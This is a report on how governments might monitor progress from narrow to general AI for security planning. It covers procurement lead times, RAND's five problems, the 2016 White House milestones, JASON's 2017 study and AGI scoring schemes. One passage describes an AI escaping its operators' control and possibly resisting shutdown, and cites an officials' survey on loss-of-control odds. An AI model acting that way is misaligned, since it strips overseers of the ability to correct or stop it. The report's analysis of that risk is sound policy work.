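# Monitoring progress from narrow to general artificial intelligence for national security assessment

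## What is being monitored, and what a security assessment needs from it

Monitoring progress toward general artificial intelligence (AI) means regularly collecting evidence on how close computer systems have come to matching people across most kinds of mental work. Governments want that evidence because many of their decisions, such as which weapons to buy, take a decade or more to produce results. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported in its *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) that major US weapon programmes take over 12 years on average to deliver a capability. GAO expects that average to rise. Officials who settle the design of a combat aircraft in 2026 are therefore deciding what an air force will fly in about 2038. Whether the aircraft needs a pilot and what kinds of cyberattack its software must survive will depend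 on what AI can do by then.

The Pentagon also has a faster route for rapid prototyping and fielding, which it intends programmes to finish within five years. GAO found that 18 of the 40 programmes that entered this route between 2018 and 2025 did so with immature technologies. It wants the department to start only with mature technologies or to develop immature ones separately. A planner who follows that advice cannot simply design a programme around AI that is still immature, so even on this shorter timeline someone has to estimate when the AI will be ready.

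### Narrow, general-purpose and general AI

Narrow AI does one task or a small family of tasks. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) gives image recognition as its example. A program that picks out tanks in satellite photographs may do so better than any human analyst, but it cannot write a memo about them.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines general-purpose AI as models that "can perform a wide variety of tasks". For example, the same ChatGPT model can translate a letter, write code and explain a tax form. The definition sets no level of skill, so a model that did many tasks badly would still qualify.

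General AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), is a system that matches people across most cognitive tasks. No system is universally accepted as an example. A hypothetical single system could do the work of a tax lawyer and a chemist, then learn a logistics officer's job on request. The briefing paper for the Capitol forum defines AGI as a system that can perform most economically valuable cognitive tasks, including AI research, at or above the level of a skilled person.

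Researchers place superintelligence, which would exceed people in virtually every domain, above general AI. Since 29 September 2026, however, the US executive branch has used "Super Intelligence" as its name for AI in general. Croxton (2026), in *'Super Intelligence'*, an article for the trade publication Defense One, described President Trump as trying to rebrand AI with an existing term of art. An American official who uses the term may therefore be referring to existing AI, such as a chatbot.

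The line between narrow and general AI is hard to draw because breadth and skill vary separately. A chess program plays extremely well but can do almost nothing else. A chatbot can attempt a wide range of tasks, but its skill varies among them, and it may excel at research mathematics yet fail at things most people find simple. We can usually assume that a person who proves new theorems can also do basic arithmetic, but similar assumptions are unreliable for a model, so an examiner who tests it on only a few hard tasks learns little about how it performs on easy ones.

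General AI may therefore have no arrival date. Speakers at the Capitol forum expected the important abilities to appear unevenly and piecemeal. Mitre and Predd, in *On the Geopolitics of AGI*, an essay on work at the research organisation RAND, call the threshold "unknown, potentially unknowable". Researchers have proposed several formal definitions and legislators have written others, but even casual definitions show the practical difficulty, which is that each would lead a government to monitor something different. One speaker at the forum described general AI as millions of programmers limited only by computing power. Another spoke of "deception machines" that would leave governments in permanent uncertainty, and another of a system that could "automate the process of automation". A government that adopted the programmer definition would measure software work. One that feared deception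 would watch influence campaigns, and one that feared automated automation would want to know what was happening inside AI companies' research departments. These governments could raise the alarm in different years about the same developments.

### Who assesses, and for whom

A national security assessment is a written judgement about what could harm a country, for the people who decide its policy and spending. In the United States, the best-known public one comes from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the country's spy agencies. Congress requires it, and ODNI's National Intelligence Council prepared the 2026 edition with the rest of the agencies. The *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026) mainly covers the next twelve months and lists policymakers, soldiers and domestic police among those it serves.

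ODNI's threat assessment has a short chapter on AI, next to quantum computing. According to *USA:n tiedustelun uhka-arvio nostaa tekoälyn suurimmaksi uhaksi*, an article on the Finnish news site Verkkouutiset, ODNI treats AI as a force that reshapes the standing threats from China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and terrorist groups, not as an actor or a capability of its own. This seems reasonable for a one-year outlook, but it is much less useful to someone buying an aircraft for 2038.

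The National Intelligence Council and the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment did longer-range work. The Council produced Global Trends, a series for each new administration. The series began in 1997 and looked fifteen to twenty years ahead, according to the column *How Tulsi Gabbard Is Censoring the Future*. ODNI's *National Intelligence Council* web page explains that it was meant to prepare readers for a range of possible futures and made no specific prediction. Net assessment means comparing one side's trends, risks and opportunities with the other's. The Office of Net Assessment dates to 1973, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth Orders Changes to Pentagon’s Office of Net Assessment*. The think tank CNAS (2025) put its staff at about a dozen and its research budget at roughly $20 million, and credited it with foreseeing China's military challenge decades early.

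Both were cut in 2025, so fewer people in Washington now have the job of thinking fifteen years ahead. In March Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the closure of the Office of Net Assessment, although the official statement that Small Wars Journal (2025) reprinted also called for a plan to rebuild it. In August the then director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, cut the Strategic Futures Group, the team that wrote Global Trends. Axios' *Tulsi Gabbard green-lights plans to slash ODNI staff* (2025) quotes her reason, that the group and a sister body had served as "hubs for injecting partisan priorities into intelligence projects". The column on Gabbard adds that she also cancelled an edition that the team had already drafted. The Spokesman-Review's *U.S. intelligence agency quietly cut about 200 jobs since June 1* reports that by the summer of 2026 the National Intelligence Council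 itself had lost about 20 people, including senior officers who oversaw analysis on Russia, China and Europe.

### Capability, intent and lead time

ODNI says part of its task is to give early warning of changes to "adversary intent and capabilities". Capability is what an actor could do if it chose to, and intent is what it means to do. Analysts judge them separately because the evidence differs. Satellite images can show how many tanks a country has, but a plan to use them may exist only in the minds of a few people. An assessment also has to determine lead time, both how long a rival needs to acquire a capability and how long one's own side needs to prepare for it.

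AI makes each of these harder to judge. A new model can change capability on the day it is released, or earlier, since its developer may use it privately for months. Companies' intent now matters as well as governments'. In his spoken Senate testimony in March 2025, Jim Mitre of RAND said one difficulty is that the government is not the one developing the technology, and participants in the Capitol forum thought rivalry between companies was driving the race more than any state plan. American analysts therefore have to follow domestic companies as well as foreign governments.

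A country can have a good model well before its armed forces use it. The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* argues that a gap of a few months between American and Chinese models means little, because armed forces take years to absorb AI. That argument may be too broad, since it fits weapons and command systems, where training and procurement set the pace, better than cyberattack, where the model can carry out much of the attack with little new equipment. But it shows why an assessor needs to know more than which country has the best model to judge which has the advantage.

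### RAND's five problems

*Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (Mitre, 2025), written testimony to US senators, opens by asking what the US government would do if an AI laboratory announced that its next model could supply the equivalent of one million programmers, each as good as the top 1 percent of human programmers. Mitre then lists five problems that general AI could bring, and they call for rather different kinds of monitoring.

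The first item on the list is a sudden "wonder weapon". Mitre's example is a system so good at finding holes in an enemy's cyberdefences that its owner could attack and leave the enemy unable to retaliate. To assess this threat, analysts need to know which model is the best in the world and who holds it, perhaps before any public release.

A systemic shift in national power would come more slowly, as armed forces adopted general AI. The technology could change old military balances, such as those between hiding and finding or between precision and mass. Mitre adds that in military history, the ability to adopt a technology has tended to matter more than making the breakthrough first. An analyst concerned about this shift would spend less time on frontier AI and more on counting what armed forces have put into service.

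A model could also help nonexperts by acting as a "malicious mentor" that explains, step by step, how to make a dangerous weapon. Mitre concedes that knowing how to build a weapon of mass destruction is a long way from building one, though he thinks AI agents may help with the building as well. For this problem, the best publicly available model matters more than the best model in existence.

The fourth problem is a system that escapes its operators' control and acts independently, and might even resist shutdown. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Dozens of current, former officials see at least a 10% chance humans*, reported on a survey in which dozens of current and former officials put the chance of humans losing control of AI at 10% or more. Nearly half of the respondents serve or have served in the Defense Department. Although the survey is good evidence of officials' fears, it is weak evidence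 of how AI systems will behave.

The last problem is instability. Countries racing toward general AI may act on what they believe a rival has, so Mitre counts perceived capabilities and rivals' intentions, as well as actual capabilities, as causes of conflict. An inaccurate assessment can therefore do damage. NSI's *Artificial General Intelligence’s Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025) reports that Mitre also stressed that progress on one problem could worsen another. For example, a government could keep its best model away from criminals by hiding it, but its rivals might then imagine something more dangerous.

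Mitre says only that each of these problems might happen, gives no probabilities, and calls the pace of progress uncertain and hotly debated. He argues for planning because general AI is plausible and its consequences would be very large. The Capitol forum heard that some people reject this argument because they think the concept is too incoherent or the prospect too distant to deserve sustained attention from policymakers. Better monitoring would help settle the disagreement about how distant general AI is. In its "Day After AGI" exercises, RAND rehearses the decision by simulating a meeting of the National Security Council's Principals Committee, the senior officials who would have to recommend a response.

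### From a score to a warning

People who do this work use four terms in fixed senses. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets researchers compare systems. A *milestone* is a named achievement that observers count as a step toward general AI, such as a program's first victory over a world champion at some game. An *indicator* is an observable sign that analysts choose in advance because a change in it would alter their assessment. Choosing in advance matters because, after a surprise, anyone can find a sign that pointed to it. *Indications and warning* is the intelligence practice of watching a list of indicators so that analysts can alert decision-makers in time to act. A military list might include cancelled leave and field hospitals moving toward a border.

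A benchmark score can serve as an indicator only if someone has said beforehand which score would change which judgement, and mostly nobody has. Participants in the Capitol forum complained that existing benchmarks are poorly suited to strategic risk, and cited the entrance test for American law schools as the kind of exam that should not define general AI. They wanted signposts more directly tied to the danger: a system that automates a substantial part of research and development, works for long periods without supervision, or contributes meaningfully to military decisions. They also proposed watching for a rise in bioweapons activity, which requires no access to any AI system.

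The complaint is fair, but it is harder for analysts to agree on whether a signpost has been reached than on a test score. They can argue for a long time over how much automated research is "substantial", and that may delay the warning.

To be useful in a security assessment, a monitoring method must help answer at least one of four questions: how capable the best systems are, who has them, how fast this is changing, and how much warning remains.

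"The best systems" means frontier models, the most capable ones at a given date, and an assessment has to cover their breadth as well as their peak skill. Who has them is partly a question of access and partly one of secrecy. Carlos Perez of the security firm TrustedSec told The Cipher Brief that China operates models it has not made public, so the true gap with the United States could be smaller or larger than published comparisons suggest. Speed matters because a level of capability alone does not show when general AI might arrive. According to the Capitol forum, experts' forecasts of general AI have repeatedly been wrong, and their timelines have kept getting shorter.

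The question of warning depends on the other three and on how long a government needs to prepare. The remaining warning is the time until a capability arrives minus that preparation time, and it can be negative. The more sceptical voices that the Federation of American Scientists cites put general AI ten to twenty years away, which means 2035 to 2045 counting from the date of the forum. If it arrived in 2045, the aircraft that officials begin in 2026 and receive in 2038 would have seven years of service before its assumptions failed. Others, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, have suggested that general AI could come within this decade. If it came in 2030, the aircraft would be eight years late. *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) reported in November 2026 that some experts think superintelligent AI, a higher bar than general AI, may arrive as soon as 2027, which would be too soon even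 for the Pentagon's five-year route.

An assessor cannot avoid this problem by waiting for better data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evidence dilemma" in which a government that acts too early may entrench measures that do not work, while one that waits for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed. The harm from a false alarm or a missed warning depends on the decision being made. A contingency plan or a war game costs little and is worth having under any of these dates, which is why participants in the Capitol forum called such steps "no-regrets". The date matters a great deal for a weapon programme that takes twelve years.

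## The White House milestones of 2016 and the JASON report of 2017

In 2016 the White House published a short list of milestones that might show that general AI was approaching, and asked a subcommittee to watch for them. The subcommittee belonged to the National Science and Technology Council, through which the White House coordinates science policy. Its members came from twenty departments and agencies, including the Pentagon, the CIA, the National Security Agency and ODNI. Ed Felten, its co-chair and a deputy US chief technology officer, announced the group that May. In a statement in Robohub's *White House launches public workshops on AI issues* (2016), he said it would monitor "technology milestones" in government, industry and abroad. Its findings came out in October as the council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016).

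### Decades away

The Council described narrow AI by its applications, such as playing strategic games, translating languages and recognising images. It described general AI as a "notional future AI system" that would behave at least as intelligently as a person "across the full range of cognitive tasks". This definition is stricter than the Capitol forum's, which covers only most economically valuable tasks. Under the Council's wording, a single cognitive task that people still did better would mean that general AI had not been reached, so no alarm would be raised.

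The Council saw a "broad chasm" between narrow and general AI. Each narrow application seemed to need its own methods, so researchers could not extend one narrow solution into general intelligence, and decades of attempts had made little headway. The Council agreed with what it called the consensus of private-sector experts, that general AI was "at least decades" away. The covering letter was more specific, calling broad, human-level machine intelligence "very unlikely" within 20 years, or before October 2036.

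The evidence in the same document was less settled. The Council cited a survey in which half of the AI researchers saw at least a 50% chance of human-level general AI by 2040. That view is hard to reconcile with thinking general AI very unlikely by 2036. The Council called the survey's predictions highly uncertain, and it had some reason to distrust optimists. Herb Simon, a pioneer of the field, predicted in 1957 that computers would outplay people at chess within a decade, but it took 40 years.

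The National Science and Technology Council concluded that concerns about superintelligent general AI, a prospect decades away, "should have little impact on current policy". It argued that the right policies for the near and medium term were almost exactly the same whether or not those fears were justified. It said officials should deal with the security, privacy and safety problems that AI already caused, and fund research on longer-term capabilities. This reasoning works well for a privacy rule or a research grant, but less well for a weapon programme, whose designers have to guess more than a decade ahead.

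Readers focused on different parts of the passage. MIRI, a research institute concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, liked the advice to fund long-term research and called the result "very promising" in *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016). *The White House reveals proposals to research and fund AI*, an Engadget news story from the day of release, reported that general AI was decades away and should have little impact on policy, but did not mention the milestones.

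### Milestones in place of dates

The first reason to monitor progress anyway is that past forecasts were poor. The National Science and Technology Council cited a review of fifty years of technology forecasts, which found that forecasts more than ten years ahead were rarely better than coin-flips. Another review covered 95 predictions about AI from 1950 to 2012, most of which expected general AI within 20 years. If forecasters say "within 20 years" in both 1960 and 2010, planners can learn very little from them about when general AI will arrive.

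A milestone can be useful even if nobody can predict when it will be reached. If general AI cannot arrive before some other achievement, A, an analyst can be slightly reassured until A happens and more alert afterwards. The Council left most of this reasoning implicit and wrote only that milestones could "represent or foreshadow" large leaps. The method gives warning only if A does come first, observers can recognise it, and enough time remains to act before general AI arrives. The Council did not estimate that remaining time for any of its milestones.

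The milestones came from researchers. At the workshops and meetings of 2016, officials asked them how a government could tell that general AI was getting close, and the Council sorted the answers into three types with an example of each:

- Success at broader, less structured tasks. Narrow systems would gradually widen until a single one covered many loosely defined jobs. The example was a housecleaning robot as capable as a person at the full range of routine housecleaning.
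- Unification of different "styles" of AI. Researchers would merge methods that had each suited different applications. The example was a single method that could handle a larger set of applications than any one method had managed before.
- Solutions to specific technical challenges, most often transfer learning, which means reusing what a model has learned on one task to learn another. The example was a model that had learned to translate English into Spanish and could then learn Chinese-to-French translation, or writing poetry in Russian, much more quickly.

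Each type rests on a different theory of how general AI will come about, and some of these theories may be wrong. If transfer learning leads to general AI, the robot may come years later, and a government waiting for the robot would then get no warning. The Council did not say which milestones had to come before others, a question RAND took up in 2026.

Three recommendations covered monitoring. Under Recommendation 10, the subcommittee was to monitor AI and "report regularly to senior Administration leadership," especially on milestones. It was also to update the list of milestones as expert opinion changed and consider reporting to the public. Under Recommendation 11, the government was to monitor AI in other countries, again with special attention to milestones, to get early warning of changes that might require a different US policy. The recommendation didn't specify an agency to do this.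 Under Recommendation 12, industry was asked to keep the government informed, including about how likely companies were to reach a milestone soon.

Recommendation 12 was probably the most important, but it set no deadline and did not require anyone to report. Although most basic research was still public in 2016, the Council warned that competition might make commercial laboratories more secretive and monitoring harder. Voluntary reporting is least reliable under those conditions.

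### JASON's answers to the Pentagon

JASON is a group of scientists that advises the US government, often in secret. In 2016 the Pentagon's research and engineering office asked it to explain the recent advances in AI, how they related to general AI, and what basic research the department should support. JASON's *Perspectives on Research in Artificial Intelligence and Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) responds to this request and includes short answers to four questions about how far the science had advanced.

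| What the Pentagon asked | JASON's reply |
|---|---|
| Have the breakthroughs happened that would let a machine acquire knowledge in a general way? | Generally no. Progress is enormous but still advances one domain at a time. |
| Is there enough progress to create elements of general reasoning, planning and problem-solving in open, uncertain settings? | Deep learning works in some such settings, notably self-driving cars in cities, but this did not come from creating elements of general intelligence. |
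| Do scientists understand social cognition well enough to build systems that users trust and that represent users' goals? | No on trust. Considerable potential on goals. |
| Can anyone verify that AI agents will do what people want? | Verification is immature. |

Deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data, had by then transformed much of AI, but JASON saw "no present signs of any corresponding revolution in AGI". It described general AI as a small research area whose public profile was out of proportion to its size or success, and expected the new technologies to affect the area only modestly.

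JASON therefore advised the Pentagon to keep its spending on general AI "modest" and to significantly support AI that augments human performance. It also wanted the department to fund research in the fastest-moving areas of AI, including deep learning, and to employ knowledgeable people to track them. Much of the rest of the advice concerned reliability, because JASON thought deep learning was weak on qualities a weapon needs, such as failing predictably and being easy to maintain.

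JASON's evidence was incomplete because its briefings were unclassified, came largely from academics and did not cover the Pentagon's own development programmes. It also found that, increasingly, only large organisations with huge data sets and many processors could do cutting-edge AI research, so it perhaps should have spent more of its time with those organisations.

The press made the study sound more sweeping than it was. Motherboard ran the headline *Elite Scientists Have Told the Pentagon That AI Won't Threaten Humanity*. JASON had written that claims of an existential threat seemed uninformed to most computer scientists. This described their opinion in 2017 and did not guarantee that later systems would be safe.

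### Which milestones have researchers met?

The housecleaning robot looks like the most clearly missed milestone. Robohub reported in November 2026 that a new report from AI100, Stanford University's long-running study of the field, lists embodied AI (systems that act through a physical body, such as robots) as an open grand challenge. This evidence is indirect, because it concerns the whole field rather than a test of robots in people's homes, but the report probably would not list embodied AI this way if a machine could already do all the routine cleaning as well as a person.

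Whether researchers had met the milestone on unifying methods depends on how one reads it. In January 2017, three months after the White House published its list, JASON observed that deep neural networks already ran most applications in image classification, object detection, speech recognition and language understanding. These had been separate specialities with their own techniques, so a single family of methods now covered a larger domain that had previously needed several. That more or less matches the milestone's wording, and on a literal reading researchers had met it almost as soon as it was published, perhaps earlier.

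A stricter reader would want one trained system, not just one method, to do all the different jobs. By that standard, general-purpose models such as ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, are much better evidence.

Transfer learning has the same problem. JASON advised the Pentagon that it could take a public neural network trained to recognise ordinary images, leave most of it fixed, and retrain only the top few layers for military images. This form of transfer learning was usable in January 2017, but it moved knowledge from images to other images, a much narrower transfer than from Spanish translation to Russian poetry. ChatGPT could handle both translation and poetry by late 2022, but it had learned from text in many languages at once, so nobody had trained it on one pair of languages and then measured how quickly it learned the next.

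An analyst could therefore have declared two of the three milestones met in early 2017 or waited until late 2022, and either reading would have fit the wording. The gap of nearly six years is about half the time a major weapon programme takes. Worse, an analyst who chose the early date would have been raising the alarm just as the Pentagon's own advisers reported no sign of a revolution in general AI.

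The robot milestone is better specified because it at least includes a task and a human standard, but someone would still have to decide which chores are routine, whose house the robot must clean, and how much damage it may cause. The Turing test, which the National Science and Technology Council described in a footnote on history and left off its list, has a more definite procedure than any of the three. A judge chats by text with an unseen partner and guesses whether it is a person or a computer. But the Council's description does not specify how many judges the computer must fool or how long they may question it.

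Making a milestone more precise does not ensure that it measures progress toward general AI, as an example from the JASON report shows. In 1997, after a computer beat the world chess champion, a New York Times article argued that the board game Go was different, and that a machine's victory over a human Go champion would be a sign of AI becoming "as good as the real thing". Google's AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, so the milestone was unambiguously met. But AlphaGo won by combining neural networks with massive search and trial-and-error learning, and JASON saw no breakthrough in general machine cognition. It concluded that the boundary between existing AI and hoped-for general AI keeps moving as AI succeeds.

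Go was a precise milestone, but reaching it did not mean what people had expected. The White House milestones were closer to what people cared about, but it was nearly impossible to tell when one had been reached. A better milestone needs a fixed test and a reason to believe that no narrow method could pass it. The 2016 list also did not link any of its milestones to a decision.

### How the forecasts have held up

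The White House forecast is still unresolved because ten of the 20 years given in the covering letter remain. But the consensus behind it no longer exists, now that people such as Sam Altman suggest general AI could arrive within this decade.

JASON's expectation that deep learning would affect general AI only modestly has proved less accurate. The broadest systems in use are deep neural networks that companies trained on very large amounts of data, the combination JASON spent most of its study explaining. The study came close to describing how this might happen when it discussed a street scene with an accordion player. JASON noted that no existing system could determine whether a passer-by was likely to put money in the player's tip bag, but that a big enough data set of human activity might one day enable deep learning to produce a plausible discussion of the question.

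I think JASON was mistaken to treat general AI as the work of the few researchers who used the term. Broad ability came from mainstream deep learning, which JASON had classed as narrow AI. JASON's practical advice was better, since Pentagon staff who tracked the fastest-moving areas would still have been watching the right work.

### The missing milestone reports

A brief search of public documents found no milestone reports from the subcommittee. The subcommittee may still have written some, because Recommendation 10 called for reports to senior officials and left publication optional. The public documents suggest that the task quickly lost prominence.

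The original charter ran only until 31 July 2017, according to a co-chair's slides on the website of the HPC (high-performance computing) User Forum. In May 2018 the White House created a more senior body, the Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence. *White House Establishes AI Advisory Committee* (2018), a notice from the privacy organisation EPIC, lists six goals for the committee, including research funding, workforce training and military advantage, but not monitoring general AI. The committee's charter from the National Science and Technology Council lists five functions and mentions neither milestones nor general AI. The machine learning subcommittee continued under the new committee as its "operations and implementation arm", according to Defense One's *Here’s What the White House’s AI Committee Will Focus On* (2018).

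In July 2024 the National Science and Technology Council's *2020–2024 Progress Report* (2024) still described the subcommittee's job as "to watch for the arrival of important technology milestones", almost word for word as in 2016. The report is organised around nine federal research strategies, from long-term investment to international collaboration, none of which concerns tracking milestones toward general AI. ChatGPT's release more than a year and a half earlier would have been a good occasion to revise the list of milestones. Congress and the executive branch issued new mandates on general AI in 2025 and 2026, apparently without any published series of milestone reports to build on.

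## Scoring AI against the range of human abilities

The White House milestones of 2016 relied on officials' judgement of whether a machine had met them. Since 2023, several groups of researchers have tried to replace that judgement with a measurement that compares AI with the range of human ability. The AI industry would also benefit from such a measurement. In September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that "AGI has arrived", and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said "I do think we're there". Neither gave a definition, a test or a threshold, as AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out, so officials had no way to check the claim.

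### Levels of AGI

"Levels of AGI" (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind paper, reviewed nine definitions of AGI. All nine included breadth to some degree, but some set no standard of skill. The paper therefore rates a system on two axes. Performance is how well the system does a task compared with people, and generality is the range of tasks on which it reaches a given standard.

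| Level | Standard | Narrow example | General example (September 2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None |
| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | AlphaGo | None |
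| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures | None |

The percentiles refer to adults who have the skill in question, so a system's written English is compared only with that of literate, fluent adults. This is a harder standard than comparison with the whole population, but who counts as having a skill is debatable. For chemistry, the comparison group could be working chemists or anyone who remembers their school lessons, and choosing the broader group might raise a system's rating by a level or two.

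A general system's level is the one it reaches on most cognitive tasks. ChatGPT in 2023 wrote short essays and simple code at the Competent level but was at the Emerging level on most tasks, including mathematics and tasks that depended on factual accuracy. Morris and colleagues therefore classified it as Emerging AGI. A general system must also be able to learn new skills and ask a person for help when needed. The ability to do physical tasks adds to its generality but is not required.

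The scale is most useful for comparing definitions of AGI. Two researchers claimed in 2023 that the best language models already were AGI, and Morris and colleagues place that claim at level 1. An older definition, a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people typically do, fits level 2. OpenAI's charter, which asks for systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, is closer to level 4. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) quotes a still stricter definition, on which AI must beat the smartest humans at every cognitive skill. Two experts who disagree about whether AGI has arrived may agree about what a system can do but use definitions that fit different levels.

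However, Morris and colleagues proposed no set of tasks, so nobody can calculate a system's level. They also did not specify what share of the tasks a system must pass, though they thought it would be very high and probably below 100%. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of ways to classify such systems, the philosophers Kasirzadeh and Gabriel objected that the scale treats generality as all or nothing, and proposed five levels of generality instead. Their objection has merit, because a system could go from a tenth of cognitive tasks at the Competent level to nearly half and still be rated "Emerging AGI". A government that relied on the scale for warning would miss this progress.

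### A score out of 100

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) provides the numerical score that "Levels of AGI" lacked. Its 33 authors include Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher who warns of the technology's dangers, and Gary Marcus, a well-known sceptic of current methods. The paper defines AGI as AI that at least equals a well-educated adult in both the breadth ("versatility") and the depth ("proficiency") of mental skill. A score of 100% means that a system has reached AGI.

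Hendrycks and colleagues used the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, the model behind most modern intelligence tests, to decide which abilities make up versatility. Psychologists built the theory by giving many people many different tests and finding which scores rise and fall together. If people who do well on one memory test tend to do well on another, the two tests probably draw on a common ability. The theory puts general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning in the middle, and dozens of narrow abilities, such as remembering a list, at the bottom. One standard version has 16 broad abilities, according to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026). Hendrycks and colleagues left out six physical or sensory ones, such as touch and smell, and arranged the rest into ten abilities worth 10 points each.

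| Ability | A typical task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Name the Big Five personality traits | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a passage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a calculus problem | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out an unstated sorting rule from feedback | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Put a list of nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
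| Long-term memory storage | Recall what the user said yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Say which flat shape folds into a cube | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Say whether two rhythms match | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Do simple sums quickly; move a mouse accurately | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 scored 30 points higher than GPT-4. Of these, 17 came from reading and writing, mathematics, and reasoning, and another 10 from sight and hearing, where GPT-4 had scored zero. Both models scored zero for storing new memories. Such a model carries nothing over from one conversation to the next, so an intelligence officer using it would have to provide the same background each time.

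Developers can work around the problem by giving a model a very long text, such as all the code in a program, so that it doesn't have to remember it. They can also connect the model to a search engine so that it doesn't have to rely on what it learned in training. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and argue that they create an illusion of generality. A short job would not reveal the missing memory, because in their view a long text becomes too expensive and unwieldy only when a job requires days or weeks of accumulated context.

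The tests are less exact than the precise totals suggest. Hendrycks and colleagues described tasks and gave examples instead of writing a fixed set of questions, so anyone can grade a system by hand with the best tests available at the time. Graders can always rephrase the questions, which makes it harder for a company to cheat by training its model on them, but two graders may reach different totals. To compare scores from year to year, a government would need to keep the same graders, or at least the same written rules. It would also have to do the grading, since the paper's scores stop at GPT-5 and don't include GPT-6 Astra.

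### Nine abilities at 100% and one at zero

A system's overall score can depend heavily on how its ability scores are averaged. Suppose a system scores 100% on nine of the ten abilities and 0% on the tenth. Its arithmetic mean, the ordinary average that Hendrycks and colleagues use, is 90%, which most people would take to mean that the system is nearly general. Its geometric mean, the tenth root of the ten scores multiplied together, is 0%, because anything multiplied by zero is zero.

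The rules respond differently to small changes in the weak ability. The harmonic mean in the table below is ten divided by the sum of the reciprocals of the scores, so a weak score lowers it even more.

| Averaging rule | Weakest ability at 0% | At 1% | At 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 90% | 90.1% | 91% |
| Geometric mean | 0% | 63% | 79% |
| Harmonic mean | 0% | 9% | 53% |
| Weakest ability only | 0% | 1% | 10% |

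The arithmetic mean barely changes when the system gains a little of an ability it lacked completely. The geometric mean changes too much, jumping from 0% to 63% when the weak ability's score rises by one percentage point. Two graders could easily differ by one point on the same answers. An official who charted either mean without the ten scores beside it would mislead the reader.

Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system with a total score of 90% but no long-term memory storage would be severely limited by a kind of amnesia. They sensibly recommend publishing all ten scores along with the total, but people who quote the work tend to quote only the total.

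Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposed a total that penalises uneven profiles. The method uses a family of averages with one adjustable number, p. To find the average for a given p, one raises each score to the power p, takes the ordinary mean of the results, and then takes the pth root:

average(p) = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + s₁₀ᵖ) / 10)^(1/p)

When p is 1, the formula gives the arithmetic mean. As p falls, low scores count for more. The formula approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0, gives the harmonic mean at −1, and approaches the lowest score as p approaches negative infinity. Fourati thinks the arithmetic mean overstates current models' abilities and the harmonic mean is too harsh, and so averages the results for every value of p between −1 and 1.

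On this combined measure, GPT-5's score falls from 58% to 24% and GPT-4's from 27% to 7%. (The 58% is a point above the total in Hendrycks and colleagues' table.) The imaginary system with nine perfect abilities would score about 38%. Fourati replaces each zero with one millionth of full marks so that a single zero doesn't reduce the geometric mean to zero. The imaginary system's geometric mean is therefore 25% instead of 0%, but that figure depends entirely on the replacement value Fourati chose.

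There is a reasonable argument for some penalty. Poor working memory holds back a person's reasoning, and a machine with one broken part may not run at all, so it seems wrong to let excellent mathematical ability offset a severe memory deficit. But Fourati's evidence for this particular penalty is thin. The penalty lowers GPT-5's score from 58% to 24%, which is closer to the 10% to 18% that versions of the model scored on ARC-AGI-2, a set of reasoning puzzles. GPT-4's penalized score of 7% is close to the 6% it scored on another hard test. These are only two near matches, and a percentage of puzzles solved is not the same unit as a percentage of human ability.

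*The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) sorts tests into families, such as reasoning, memory and social interaction, and uses a system's worst result in each family instead of an average. The system reaches a level only if its worst result in every family meets that level's minimum. This kind of rule is easy to explain to a minister, who can ask which ability failed, but someone still has to choose the minimums.

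Penalties for weak abilities also suit some security questions badly. A machine's worst ability matters a great deal when assessing whether it could take over an analyst's job. But the risk of a cyberattack depends mainly on its best ability, because a machine with no long-term memory could still break into a power grid.

### DeepMind's profiles and the OECD's scales

Google DeepMind returned to the subject in March 2026 with *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), which argues that earlier efforts missed parts of human cognition and lacked robust comparisons with human performance. It proposes an alternative with ten "faculties". Eight are building blocks: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and managing one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The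 other two, problem solving and social cognition, require several of the eight at once.

DeepMind's list differs from Hendrycks and colleagues' in ways that would change the results. Speed counts for a tenth of the score in *A Definition of AGI*, but DeepMind doesn't treat it as a faculty because it depends partly on hardware and networks. Burnell and colleagues would measure it separately. DeepMind also gives metacognition its own heading, which seems right for security work because a model that can detect when it is guessing is much safer to rely on.

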